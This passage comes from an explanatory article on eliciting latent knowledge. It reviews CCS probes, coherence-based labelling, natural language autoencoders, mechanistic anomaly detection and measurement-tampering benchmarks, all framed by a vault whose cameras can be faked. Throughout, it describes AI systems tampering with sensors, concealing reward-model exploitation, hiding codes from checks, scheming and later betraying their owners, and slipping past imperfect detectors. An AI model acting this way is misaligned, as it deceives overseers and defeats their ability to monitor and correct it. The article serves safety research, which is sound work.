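| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 | Undecided (0.5) |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 | Undecided (0.5) |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | No (0.15) |

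Swapping a probe's "yes" and "no" answers doesn't change its loss, so a probe that gets every question right has the same loss as one that gets every question wrong. Burns and colleagues measured each probe's accuracy with its answers as given and with them swapped, and kept the higher one, which requires some knowledge of the correct answers. They also describe how statements joined with "and" could in principle remove the need for this knowledge.

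"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested contrast-consistent search (CCS) with six models and ten datasets, on tasks such as judging whether a film review was positive. One model had already been trained on nine of the datasets. For the other five models, the CCS probe was right 71.2% of the time on average. Asking the models directly, with a correction for any bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and guessing would have given about 50%. A probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%, so the activations contained information that CCS missed.

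In the test most relevant to the vault, the researchers put several wrongly answered questions before the real one. A model that imitates the preceding text should then answer wrongly, even if it internally represents the right answer. This had little effect on most of the models' accuracy, but UnifiedQA's fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of the CCS probe on that model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. So the model's activations still distinguished right answers from wrong ones after its output had become less reliable, which is the situation a reporter is meant to exploit.

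Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) checks consistency only within a single input, and the human simulator passes such checks automatically. If the predictor represents both what happened and what a viewer fooled by the camera would believe, the two representations fit the CCS loss equally well.

### Any feature can pass

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved something much more general. Take any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a question has an even number of letters, and let $h(q)$ be 1 if $q$ has the property and 0 if it doesn't. Now consider a probe with $p(x^+)=h(q)$ and $p(x^-)=1-h(q)$. Its loss on each question is

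$$\big[h(q)-(1-(1-h(q)))\big]^2+\min\{h(q),\,1-h(q)\}^2=0$$

Everything in the square brackets cancels, and the minimum is zero because one of $h(q)$ and $1-h(q)$ is always 0. The loss is never negative, so no probe can do better, not even one that detects truth perfectly. This probe outputs $h(q)$ for every question, which indicates only whether the number of letters is even.

The method still fails for real probes, which never output exactly 0 or 1. As the table shows, swapping a question's two probabilities reverses the answer and leaves the loss unchanged. This works for any selection of questions, so any probe has a counterpart with the same loss and any chosen pattern of answers. Farquhar and colleagues prove the same result in their second theorem, using a different transformation and a slightly corrected version of the loss.

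Like the impossibility theorem for honest training, these results show only what could happen. A weighted sum of activations may be unable to compute the number of letters in a question, and even if one can, training may never produce that probe. The probe that training produces depends on the model, the wording of the prompt and the details of the training procedure. Nobody had a good argument that these factors favour knowledge, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments.

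Their main results come from Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They trained CCS probes from 50 random starting points and compared them with two standard methods that don't use consistency. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the activations vary most, and k-means sorts the activations into two clusters.

One experiment added a random word, either "Banana" or "Shed", to the end of each text about a film review. PCA, k-means and CCS all classified the reviews well without the extra word, but their accuracy dropped to 50% with it. PCA, k-means and many of the CCS probes sorted the texts by the extra word instead, and a substantial number of the CCS probes did so with 100% accuracy.

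A real dataset is unlikely to contain such a strange feature, so another experiment used an opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies, then added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random. The methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to classify the reviews. A model also trained to follow instructions gave a similarly clear result only when the prompt repeated the opinion several times. The probes may not have detected an opinion at all, because, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, a probe could get the same score by checking whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matched the answer at the end of the text.

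In the experiment most similar to the vault problem, the model had to infer Alice's opinion. The task was to identify the topic of a text. In the prompt's worked examples, Alice answered correctly except when the topic was a company, where she gave a wrong answer because she dislikes capitalism. Half the test texts were about companies. The researchers used only the texts on other topics, where Alice's answers match the truth, to decide which of a probe's outputs meant "yes". Almost half the CCS probes then gave Alice's wrong answers about companies, while doing well on the other topics. The rest mostly gave the correct answers about companies, and the two groups of probes differed only in their random starting weights.

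This is how a human simulator behaves. PCA and k-means were more accurate than CCS here, although the activations also visibly grouped by Alice's opinion. A probe trained with labels did well in all these experiments, so the correct answers were available inside the model.

The experiments also raise doubts about how much consistency contributed to the original results. CCS and PCA agreed more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would have. According to an analysis by Scott Emmons that Farquhar and colleagues cite, a version of PCA was 97–98% as effective as CCS in Burns and colleagues' experiments. The successes may therefore come mainly from the contrast pairs, which make the difference between true and false texts stand out.

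The wording of the prompt mattered too. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, accuracy improved when the prompt told the model to interpret each question literally. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such an instruction should make no difference to a method that detects what the model knows. That may be slightly too strong, since the instruction could also change what the model works out before it answers. Either way, whoever runs the method has to choose a prompt without a principled way to do so and, in a case like the vault, without correct answers to check the results against.

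Farquhar and colleagues expect that adding further consistency requirements would remove distractions like "Banana" but not ones like Alice, because a person's beliefs are also mostly consistent. Burns had suggested that only a few features would behave like truth, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there are so few, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures, superstitious people and many famous individuals.

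Labels on easy questions would eliminate most of these candidates. A probe that tracks astrologers' beliefs, for instance, would soon make an obvious mistake. But the labels would not eliminate a probe that tracks the beliefs of a careful, well-informed person, and those beliefs are the wrong answers that matter in the vault. The researchers could easily catch Alice's errors because they could read the reviews and the texts about companies themselves.

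### Labels that predict one another

CCS compares two answers to one question. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, including Burns, 2025) describes internal coherence maximization (ICM), a cross-input check that compares the answers to many questions at once. The language model itself does the checking, so ICM doesn't depend on what people believe about the pattern of answers.

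ICM searches for a complete set of labels $D$ for a dataset. Hide one label, show the model the other examples with their labels, and see how probable it finds the hidden one. Labels that all follow a single idea the model recognizes, such as "this calculation is correct", will be easy to predict from each other. The score for the set is

$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i \log P\big(y_i\mid x_i,\;D\setminus (x_i,y_i)\big)-I(D)$$

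where $y_i$ is the label of example $x_i$, $I(D)$ counts contradictions between labels, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. Without the count of contradictions, labelling every example "true" would score very well. The rules for contradictions are simple. Two different answers to the same question cannot both be true, and if response A is better than response B, then B is not better than A.

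Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the search builds one up gradually:

1. Give a few examples, typically eight, random labels.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model finds most probable given the labels so far.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try every consistent pair of labels for the two examples involved and keep the pair with the best score.
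4. Keep the change if it raises $U$. If it lowers $U$ by $\delta$, keep it anyway with probability $e^{-\delta/T}$, where $T$ falls as the search goes on.
5. Repeat from step 2. The search can return to an example and change its label.

Accepting some changes for the worse keeps the search from getting stuck on its early guesses. A change that lowers the score by 1 is accepted 61% of the time when $T$ is 2, but only 14% of the time when $T$ has fallen to 0.5. When the search ends, the researchers train the model on the resulting labels.

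The results were much better than those of CCS. On TruthfulQA and a set of school mathematics problems, models trained on their own labels did as well as models trained on the correct labels. At judging which of two responses was more helpful and harmless, they did better than models trained on ordinary human annotators' labels. Wen and colleagues at first thought the findings were too good to be true. They repeated the experiment with a file that contained no correct labels, in case the answers had leaked into training, and one of them independently reproduced the findings with different code and a different model.

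They also used a version of the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The model labelled 5,000 pairs of responses, and those labels replaced human ones in determining what the assistant's training rewarded. On average, the assistant scored about the same as one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels. It did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and coding.

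The model did outperform people on one of the tasks. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, it had to pick the one written by the man. Five human annotators were right about 60% of the time, while the model trained on its own labels was right 80% of the time, as often as a model trained on the correct labels. Training on the annotators' labels did not bring out this ability. Those labels never contradicted each other, so answers can be perfectly consistent in this sense and still be wrong 40% of the time.

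This is some of the best evidence that coherence can bring out knowledge that human labellers lack, but the experiment is still very different from the vault. The bloggers had stated their own gender, so the researchers could measure the model's accuracy. Also, nobody had chosen the posts to mislead readers, whereas the vault's planner chooses plans by how good the video looks. Datasets with staged sensor tampering are closer to the vault in that second respect.

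Wen and colleagues also designed a task that ICM was bound to fail. They pretended to strongly prefer poems about the sun, and made pairs of poems in which only one contained the word "sun". The model had to say which poem was better without being told about the preference. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model's idea of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. This shows that ICM finds the idea the model most readily connects with the task, whether or not the researchers have that idea in mind.

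Qiu and colleagues formalize this condition. They treat the pretrained model as a set of prior preferences among possible behaviours, and prove that optimizing for coherence works when those preferences are a good approximation to the process that generates the data. On this view, ICM only seems to use no supervision, because the model's pretraining text already contained the information that distinguishes good labels from bad ones.

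This is a reason for concern in the vault if the model has learned mostly from human writing. Suppose the owners ask for labels on 100 videos, "diamond there" or "diamond gone". If the labels follow the truth, and the model gives each one a probability of 90% based on the others, they score 100 × ln 0.9, or about −10.5 (with $\alpha=1$). Labels that follow what a viewer would believe may be easier to predict, because they depend only on what the video shows. If the model gives each of those a probability of 95%, they score about −5.1. Neither set contains a contradiction, so the search would select the viewer's beliefs, which have the higher score. It would select the truth if the truth were easier for the model to predict, as it evidently was in the case of the bloggers. Nobody knows which would be easier for a predictor that tracks tampering in terms unfamiliar to people.

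### Turning activations into text

The probes and labels in these experiments cover only the questions that somebody thought to ask. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a system developed at Anthropic that writes a free-form description of a model's internal state. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts. The verbalizer describes the activations from one point in a text in words, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activations from those words alone.

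If $h$ is the list of activations and $z$ is the description, training lowers the average of

$$\lVert h-\text{reconstructor}(z)\rVert^2$$

Both parts start as copies of the model under study, but the reconstructor keeps only the earlier layers. The verbalizer writes nonsense at first because it has never had to read an activation as if it were a word. The researchers therefore first train both parts on summaries by another model, Claude Opus 4.5, which saw the original text and guessed what a model reading it might be thinking about. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to good reconstructions, while the reconstructor learns to use the descriptions.

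A score of 0 means the reconstructor does no better than always giving the average activations, and a score of 1 means it recovers the actual activations perfectly. The score is about 0.3 to 0.4 after the preliminary training and 0.6 to 0.8 for the finished systems.

This is close to the popular contest idea of rewarding a reporter when its answers help a second AI guess the predictor's activations. The judges objected that the answers could carry a hidden code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for one by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts or translating them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. The score fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. This is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording. But paraphrasing would not remove a code that depends on which claims the verbalizer makes, and the judges' harder counterexample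 used that kind of code.

Other checks compare the descriptions with information researchers can establish independently. In five tests of whether the descriptions contained information that should have been in the activations, results improved during training, though sometimes only slightly. On one classification test, the system for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86%. The descriptions also mostly agreed with those from sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler components.

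The researchers also edited a description to see whether the model's behaviour changed to match. Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme about a carrot, and the description suggested that it planned to end on "rabbit". They replaced the rabbit with a mouse throughout the description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's state. The intervention worked about half the time, with the model ending the line on "mouse" or "house". When an edit changes behaviour as expected, that is better evidence for the description than its plausibility alone.

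### How often the descriptions are wrong

The verbalizer often invents things. When it described a text about Korean historical records, for example, it named a source that the text didn't mention. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that, for the Opus 4.6 system, claims about the theme of a text were accurate 64% of the time, claims about a particular person or thing 28%, and claims about details 24%. Anyone can check these claims against the text the model was reading, but there is no such check for claims about what the model was thinking, which are the ones that would matter in the vault.

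Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found two signs that a claim is true, though neither is reliable. True claims are more likely to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring words. Deleting a true claim also harms the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, but the effect is too noisy to judge individual claims. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, so better reconstruction did not make the descriptions more accurate.

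*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, from the summer 2026 cohort of the MATS research training programme, describes a more severe test. The researchers trained two systems on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. One began with ordinary summaries, and the other with summaries in which they had told Claude to make every statement false. After the preliminary training, the system that began with false summaries was far behind in reconstruction. Reinforcement learning then nearly closed the gap without making the claims true.

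| | Began with ordinary summaries | Began with false summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction score after preliminary training | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Reconstruction score at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Accurate claims after preliminary training | 21% | 0.08% |
| Accurate claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, a summary for general readers, stresses that descriptions become more informative as the reconstruction improves. But the reconstruction score is a poor guide to whether a description is true. In this experiment, the ordinary system's claims became less accurate as its reconstruction improved. The larger Opus 4.6 system makes far more accurate claims despite its lower score of 0.61.

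The false summaries were partly true, so the result doesn't show that a wholly false account can pass a consistency check almost as well as a true one. Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when told to make everything up. That word may account for most of the score, because another system, trained only on the last paragraph of each summary, reached 0.67. The false claims around it could be filler, or they could vary with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor has learned to decode, which would be the kind of code that paraphrasing can't detect. The experiment doesn't settle which, and both the model and the training set were small.

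Training did remove useless falsehoods. When the researchers added a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to every summary, it disappeared from the descriptions within the first 12% of reinforcement learning. A sentence that never changes carries no information about the activations and takes up space in a description of limited length. Training would not put the same pressure on a lie that varied with the contents of the vault.

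### Reading what a model leaves out

Despite these errors, the descriptions have revealed things that models did not mention. In one test of Opus 4.6, which partly resembles a case of a faked sensor, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, using a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. It reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool and then relied on that result. They referred to deception only at the point where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. A separate method of tracing the computation confirmed that it had worked out the answer in advance. In this test, the researchers knew the reading was false because they had arranged it.

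The researchers had no such knowledge when they studied whether Opus 4.6 suspects that it is being tested. In 10 of 16 sets of tests, more than 5% of the transcripts had a description that referred to a test. In seven of those ten sets, the model never voiced suspicion. Since nobody can observe a model's suspicions directly, the researchers checked whether the measurements changed as expected. The measurements were higher for tests than for ordinary use, mostly fell when the researchers made a test more realistic, and rose or fell when they pushed the model's internal state in either direction.

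This is a cross-input check on the verbalizer, and it has the familiar weakness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbalizer could make inferences that go beyond what the activations contain. If it recognized from the activations that the text looked like a test, and wrote that down, its descriptions would follow much the same pattern whether or not the model had drawn that conclusion. On a test involving blackmail, the measurements also detected less awareness of being tested than the model had expressed in its own words, apparently because the researchers sampled only 50 words or parts of words from each long response.

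In another experiment, researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit the known biases of the systems that score AI responses, and to conceal that it was doing so. An AI investigator using an NLA could identify the cause of this behavior without seeing the model's training data, which earlier tools had not reliably made possible. The output of an NLA that read a later layer mentioned some of the individual biases but never the idea that connected them, so an owner who read the wrong layer might have found nothing.

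The existing systems most like ARC's reporter are activation oracles, which answer specific questions about a model's activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made some by further training verbalizers on questions with known answers. The oracles' scores shifted by up to ten percentage points in either direction when the researchers reworded a question slightly, and the oracles confidently invented explanations. The researchers think a question makes this invention worse, because it suggests a plausible answer that an oracle can give without using the activations. They give more weight to what a verbalizer mentions unprompted. A vault owner who asks "Has anyone tampered with the sensors?" has the same problem, because the reporter can make up a story about tampering based on the question alone.

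Interest in tools that monitor a model's activations directly has grown because written reasoning is becoming a less complete guide to what models do. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy such tools. This is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to understand networks completely towards work that can help with safety soon.

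Verbalizers, tools that put a model's activations into words, could miss some dangers however accurate they become, because some information may be impossible for them to express. For example, a model might have a hidden trigger for bad behaviour that it cannot describe in words, even though other methods can detect it in the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have not found this to be a problem so far. But their verbalizers start as copies of language models and read the activations of such models, which learned to represent the world largely from human descriptions of it. The vault's predictor learned from video and actions, so it may be much less likely to represent tampering in a form that words can express.

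## Testing why the answers agree

Even if no words can express the tampering, it may leave a trace in how the predictor arrives at its forecast. Christiano and colleagues proposed examining this process in their original report, and the Alignment Research Center later called the approach its top candidate for solving ELK. The developers would examine why a reporter's answers agree, as well as whether they do. The direct translator's answers agree because they reveal the predictor's single model of events, while the human simulator's agree because it searches for a consistent story.

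Two reporters could therefore get the same score on every check but give their answers for different reasons, and developers might be able to detect that difference. The impossibility theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only training on behaviour, and the reasons for an answer are inside the model.

In a small example, a language model writes a story in which a character is asked the same question twice, in different words, and gives matching answers. The model may have recognized that the questions are the same, or the answers may match by coincidence. The Alignment Research Center suggests using cases like this to test whether a tool can distinguish two mechanisms that produce the same text.

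By November 2022, the team had moved almost all its work on ELK to this approach. Christiano explained that penalties on the reporter had been attempts to avoid some hard philosophical problems, and that the researchers had "given up on the easy outs".

### The normal reason for a picture

Their approach, mechanistic anomaly detection, examines why the predictor makes its forecast instead of why the reporter's answers agree. The developers collect many cases in which the diamond appears on camera and is really in the vault, and explain why the predictor forecasts that picture. When the predictor also forecasts a safe diamond for a new plan, they check whether the same explanation applies.

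The forecast has a lot of structure to explain. It specifies millions of pixels, the views from different cameras match, and the diamond looks the same from one moment to the next. The developers need to know how the finished network computes this pattern from its inputs. Its training, which rewarded accurate forecasts, explains only where the predictor came from. A simple predictor might have a variable for the diamond that keeps its value over time. A more detailed one might simulate light reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms.

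Suppose a robber replaces the diamond with a fake between two frames of video. The frames before and after the swap still match because the robber studied the diamond and made something that reflects light in the same way. The normal explanation for matching frames, that the light in both comes from the same stable arrangement of atoms, does not cover this case.

Even an atom-for-atom replica would not help the robber. A diamond's atoms normally keep their arrangement because everyday disturbances are too weak to move them. The swap is an enormous disturbance, and it leaves the same arrangement behind only because somebody planned it that way. If the robber instead plays a recording into the feed, the picture no longer depends on light from the diamond.

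Nobody expects to prove that a complicated predictor's weights produce a stable diamond. The Alignment Research Center hopes for something weaker, which it calls a heuristic argument. Such an argument estimates what a computation will do by making assumptions, such as that two quantities are independent until someone points out a connection. New information can overturn the argument. In 2022, the researchers did not have a satisfactory definition of "explanation", and finding one was a large part of their work.

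The method also differs from looking for unusual inputs, because the predictor can run its usual computation on a plan unlike anything in the training data, and may run a different one on a plan that looks ordinary.

### Deciding which reasons to trust

A real predictor probably has many mechanisms that lead it to forecast a safe diamond, and its training data may include some tampering. The Alignment Research Center's procedure allows for both. Suppose the diamond appears on camera on 10,000 training nights. On 9,000 of them nobody tried to steal it, on 990 a trap stopped the robber, and on 10 somebody tampered with the camera without the owners noticing. The developers can separate the predictor's mechanisms for these three cases, but they don't know which one corresponds to tampering. They believe tampering accounts for at most 0.2% of the nights, or 20.

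Any set of mechanisms that covers at least 9,980 nights could then be the full set of innocent ones. The developers reject a new plan if at least one such set doesn't explain the plan's good picture. "Nobody tried" and "a trap" together cover 9,990 nights, so they form such a set, and the developers reject a plan that relies on tampering because this set doesn't include it. A plan that relies on a trap passes, because every such set includes traps.

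That changes if traps are rare. If nobody had tried to steal the diamond on 9,975 nights and traps had stopped the robber on only 15, "nobody tried" and "tampering" would together cover 9,985 nights. The developers would then also have to reject plans that use traps.

The procedure also depends on dividing the explanation into real mechanisms. If the developers could divide it into individual cases instead, they could always leave out the case in question, and every plan would look suspicious.

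False alarms are more serious when the owners want something new. A commenter pointed out that a new cancer drug cannot cure a patient "for the normal reason" if there has never been a cure. Christiano replied that the patient should still look healthy on camera for the normal reason, even though the recovery has a new cause. The developers therefore have to separate the reasons for the outcome from the reasons for the picture, and they cannot do this with a single sensor.

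A small simulated world shows how several sensors might help. The world is a grid with walls, movable rocks of various colours and weights, and a diamond on a pressure plate. The plate reports the weight of whatever is on it, and two cameras each report the colour of whatever is in front of them. A robot can push things around for 200 steps before a robber wakes up and tries to push the diamond off the edge of the grid. A model learns to predict the sensor readings from the starting position and the robot's actions.

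The robot can keep the readings normal by trapping the robber. The diamond's position then explains both the colour and the weight. The robot can also keep them normal by pushing diamond-coloured rocks in front of the cameras and later getting a rock of the right weight onto the plate. The two readings then have separate immediate causes and agree only because the robot planned it that way.

The Alignment Research Center would look for where the causes of the two readings first meet. Its tentative procedure searches for an explanation that accounts for each reading in the new case but for as little as possible of their agreement. If the robot has used a new kind of trap, each reading is normal because the diamond is safe, so the explanation must include the diamond's safety. To fit the training data, it must also include the effect of that safety on the agreement between the sensors, so it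 accounts for the agreement too. If the robot has used rocks, the explanation can include their effect on each reading and leave out their effect on the agreement, which explained little or nothing in training. The agreement then remains unexplained, and the developers reject the plan.

Whether this would work depends on how explanations divide into parts, so the researchers mostly set it aside until they had a better definition. They expected ordinary training to solve the grid easily, because nothing about the grid would make a human simulator easier to learn than a direct translator. They wanted to know whether a method based on explanations could solve it too.

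### When the normal reason holds but the diamond is gone

Ramana Kumar objected that the explanation is about circuits in the predictor, which may only resemble the things people care about. On every training night, a circuit could behave like a belief that objects stay put, but then stop matching that belief in a new case. The predictor would then produce its forecast for the normal reason even though the diamond was gone.

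Kumar did not work out a specific case, but the grid suggests one. Suppose the model has a circuit that stores the colour and weight of whatever is on the plate until something with a different colour or weight arrives. This would explain the steady readings on every ordinary night. If somebody swaps the diamond for a fake of the same colour and weight, the circuit works as before.

Christiano said he did not think such a failure was possible and asked for concrete examples. His method rejects a plan if *any* adequate explanation of the ordinary nights fails to cover it, so it can reject the swap even if one explanation covers both the swap and the ordinary nights. If the model also tracks the diamond itself and uses this to forecast the readings, an explanation that depends on the diamond's position might expose the swap. If nothing in the model tracks the diamond, the model has forecast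 the readings correctly without representing the theft.

In response to that defence, Kumar also objected that the approach is unfalsifiable. A counterexample would need a predictor that knows the diamond is gone but makes its forecast for the normal reason. If knowing the diamond is gone just means having an unusual reason for the forecast, no such predictor can exist.

Christiano replied that the approach could fail in several ways. Researchers might find a network that intuitively knows the difference between two mechanisms although no explanation separates them. They might also find a plausible case in which training produces a model that carries out a complicated tampering plan, and no explanation distinguishes this from normal operation. They could recognize that as a failure without defining "know". And if ARC ever had a working method, anyone could try it on real examples of tampering.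 This answers the charge in principle, but the most decisive tests can't be run until "explanation" is defined.

Vikrant Varma raised the related difficulty that a model might consider lying throughout its training and always decide against it, which would make deceptive reasoning part of the normal explanation. Christiano proposed replacing that decision in the explanation with a constant, "tell the truth". The simplified explanation still covers the training data, but not a case in which the model decides to lie.

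Matolcsi (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, doubts that "the usual reason" for a model's behavior is so easy to define. A scheming model may do everything for a single reason: the action currently helps it gain power. That reason would explain both its good behavior in training and its later betrayal of its owners. A narrow definition of "the usual reason" would cause false alarms about harmless novelties, and a broad one would include the betrayal. Christiano's answer works only if developers can isolate the decision to be honest from the rest of the model's reasoning. The problem is less pressing in the vault, where the planner only compares scores.

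Another commenter worried about a regress in which a second AI checks the first and a third has to check the second. Christiano said that no second AI was involved. The method has to search for explanations, but a formal procedure can check any explanation it finds, so the developers would not have to trust whatever did the searching.

### Measurements that can be faked together

While ARC worked on the theory, *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) tested simpler methods that rely on the same structure. The paper introduced four datasets in which several measurements track one outcome but can all be positive even when the outcome is false.

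| Dataset | Desired outcome | Measurements | Example of a faked success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A "Diamond" object is still in a Python list | The greatest shine and hardness of anything in the list, and the list's printed description | The diamond is gone, a hard rock is in the list, and new code fakes the shine and the description |
| Generated stories | An AI meets a profit target | What an auditor would conclude from the bank's website, a call to the bank and the transactions | The AI forges a bank website and transaction records |
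| Text properties | A passage meets a condition that triggers three edits | Whether the edited passage contains positive emotions, predictions and a film reference | Other conditions trigger similar edits |
| Function correctness | A program does what its description asks | The program's test results | A function that should add two numbers doubles the first, and every test adds a number to itself |

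The diamond dataset consists of short programs in which a protector and a robber take turns altering the vault. Roger and colleagues wrote 105 templates for the two players' actions, 29 of which never lead to successful tampering. The trusted set is 5,000 programs that use only those 29 templates, and their measurements are always right. Another 20,000 programs are untrusted. In 8,000 of them, the diamond is present and every measurement is positive. In 2,000, the diamond is gone but every measurement is still positive. In 3,000, the measurements disagree, and in the remaining 7,000 they are all negative.

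A language model first learns to predict the measurements, so it serves as the predictor. Each detection method then tries to separate real successes from faked ones without seeing any true labels for the untrusted programs. A method's score, called AUROC, is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen real success above a randomly chosen faked one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect method scores 1. To set an upper bound for comparison, the researchers trained probes on the true labels, which a vault's owners would not have.

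They compared two simple baselines, which train a model to predict the measurements on the trusted cases or on all the cases, with several more specialized methods:

- **Probing for evidence of tampering** learns to separate trusted cases from cases where the measurements disagree. Disagreement usually means that someone tampered and partly failed, and the hope is that the same signs appear when tampering succeeds.
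- **Dirtiness probing** learns to separate trusted successes from all the apparent successes in the untrusted set, in the hope that the faked ones differ more from the trusted ones.
- **Probing after concept erasure** removes the information about whether all the measurements are positive from the model's activations, and then trains a probe on trusted cases using what is left.
- **Exclusion fine-tuning** trains the model to predict each measurement in every case. It also trains the model to predict whether all of them will be positive, but leaves out the untrusted apparent successes. That overall prediction should then depend on the shared cause of the measurements, the diamond, instead of on separate acts of tampering.

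On the diamond programs, probing for evidence of tampering scored 0.93, dirtiness probing 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. On the stories, the probing methods beat the baselines but were well below a nearly perfect ceiling, and exclusion fine-tuning did poorly. On text properties, probing for evidence of tampering was notably better than the baselines but not close to the ceiling. On function correctness, no method beat the simplest baselines, and the model was not good at predicting the measurements in the first place.

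Roger and colleagues describe the diamond result inconsistently. They write in one passage that four methods come close to the ceiling, and in another that none of them does.

A score of 0.93 would in any case be too low for a vault whose planner searches for plans. The researchers showed how to choose a cut-off without true labels. They aimed to let through 5% of the faked successes, and the two best methods let through 3.8% and 3.5%. If each attempt had an independent 3.8% chance of passing, a planner that tried 100 tampering plans would have about a 98% chance of finding at least one that passed. The datasets were fixed, so nothing in the experiment searched for ways past the detector.

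The methods also may not work for the intended reasons. Exclusion fine-tuning should succeed because the measurements have a common cause. But when Roger and colleagues dropped the part that trains individual measurements on the excluded cases, the score was 0.90 instead of 0.89, so they concluded that this explanation was probably wrong. The scores also hardly changed when they replaced Python's keywords and symbols in the programs with arbitrary letters, which suggests that the models were mostly using patterns in the data and not what they had learned about code. More encouragingly, the methods did about as well on types of action that were not in the training data.

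Probing for evidence of tampering requires examples of tampering that partly failed. A planner that selects for good video would produce few such examples, though people could create them deliberately, or an AI could learn to produce them in a safe environment. The method would still have trouble if some kind of tampering never left evidence when it failed. It might also fail to distinguish tampering with the sensors from protecting them against someone else's tampering, because either plan's failure could make the measurements disagree.

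### The same answer for a different reason

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, came closer to testing for an unusual cause. They trained language models to answer correctly when the question contained a name from one group (Alice) and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name from another (Bob). The detectors learned what was normal from easy Alice questions and then had to pick out the Bob cases among harder questions.

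When the faulty rule happens to give the right answer, Alice and Bob agree, and a detector has to distinguish two ways of reaching the same answer. The best detector for Mistral 7B, one of the two models, had an average AUROC of 0.93 when Alice and Bob agreed and 0.96 when they disagreed, so detection did not require their answers to differ.

That detector had already seen the harder questions, including the Bob cases, though without labels. But a vault's owners would want to catch the first attempt at tampering. Among detectors that had seen only trusted cases, the best average was 0.85 for Mistral and 0.76 for the other model, Llama 3.1 8B.

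Results differ greatly between tasks, which the averages don't show. The table gives the average result across all the detectors and the best detector's result for some of the tasks where both models had learned the two ways of answering.

| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
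| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

The best results overstate what owners could achieve, because without true labels they would not know which detector to choose. Outside arithmetic, anomalies were harder to detect in Llama, the more capable of the two models. Johnston and colleagues acknowledge that two models are too few to establish a trend.

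Most of these detectors measure how unusual the model's internal state is, without explaining its cause. A typical one takes the activations $h$ for a new question and computes their distance from the average $\mu$ over the trusted cases:

$$d(h)=\sqrt{(h-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ measures how much the activations vary, separately and together, across trusted cases, so a change adds more to the distance in a direction where those cases hardly differ. The distance can be large for a case that is new but harmless, and small for tampering if the relevant part of the computation is a tiny fraction of the whole.

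Other detectors estimated how much the answer would change if parts of the network behaved as they do on average, which gives more information about what caused the answer. These detectors did worse overall, but in some cases they did modestly better than chance when the activations gave no signal. Simply combining the two kinds of information did not improve the results.

Detectors can also succeed for an irrelevant reason. In an earlier version of the datasets, every normal question used the name Alice and every anomalous one used Bob, so a detector could do well by flagging any name other than Alice. When Johnston and colleagues used 16 names for each group and tested the detectors on unfamiliar names, detection became harder on most tasks, sometimes much harder. A detector for the vault could similarly learn to recognize only the kind of tampering its developers had staged.

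### ARC's programme since 2025

None of these experiments used the kind of explanation that ARC had in mind. Matolcsi worked on ARC's theory for just over a year and explained the reasons for becoming sceptical in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a series of posts from May 2025. ARC recommends the posts to readers who want to understand the objections. The most basic objection is that nobody has anything close to a working algorithm for mechanistic anomaly detection, or an idea of what one would look like.

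Matolcsi also expects many false alarms. Suppose a robber sends a swarm of tiny robots to take the diamond, and the AI builds its own swarm, which shoots down the robber's robots before they leave the vault. If the training data contained no such robots, it is hard to see how a detector could accept this defence as normal and still reject an equally novel way to fake the video. Others at ARC agreed about such outlandish cases. Matolcsi suspected that even an unfamiliar type of drill might set off the alarm.

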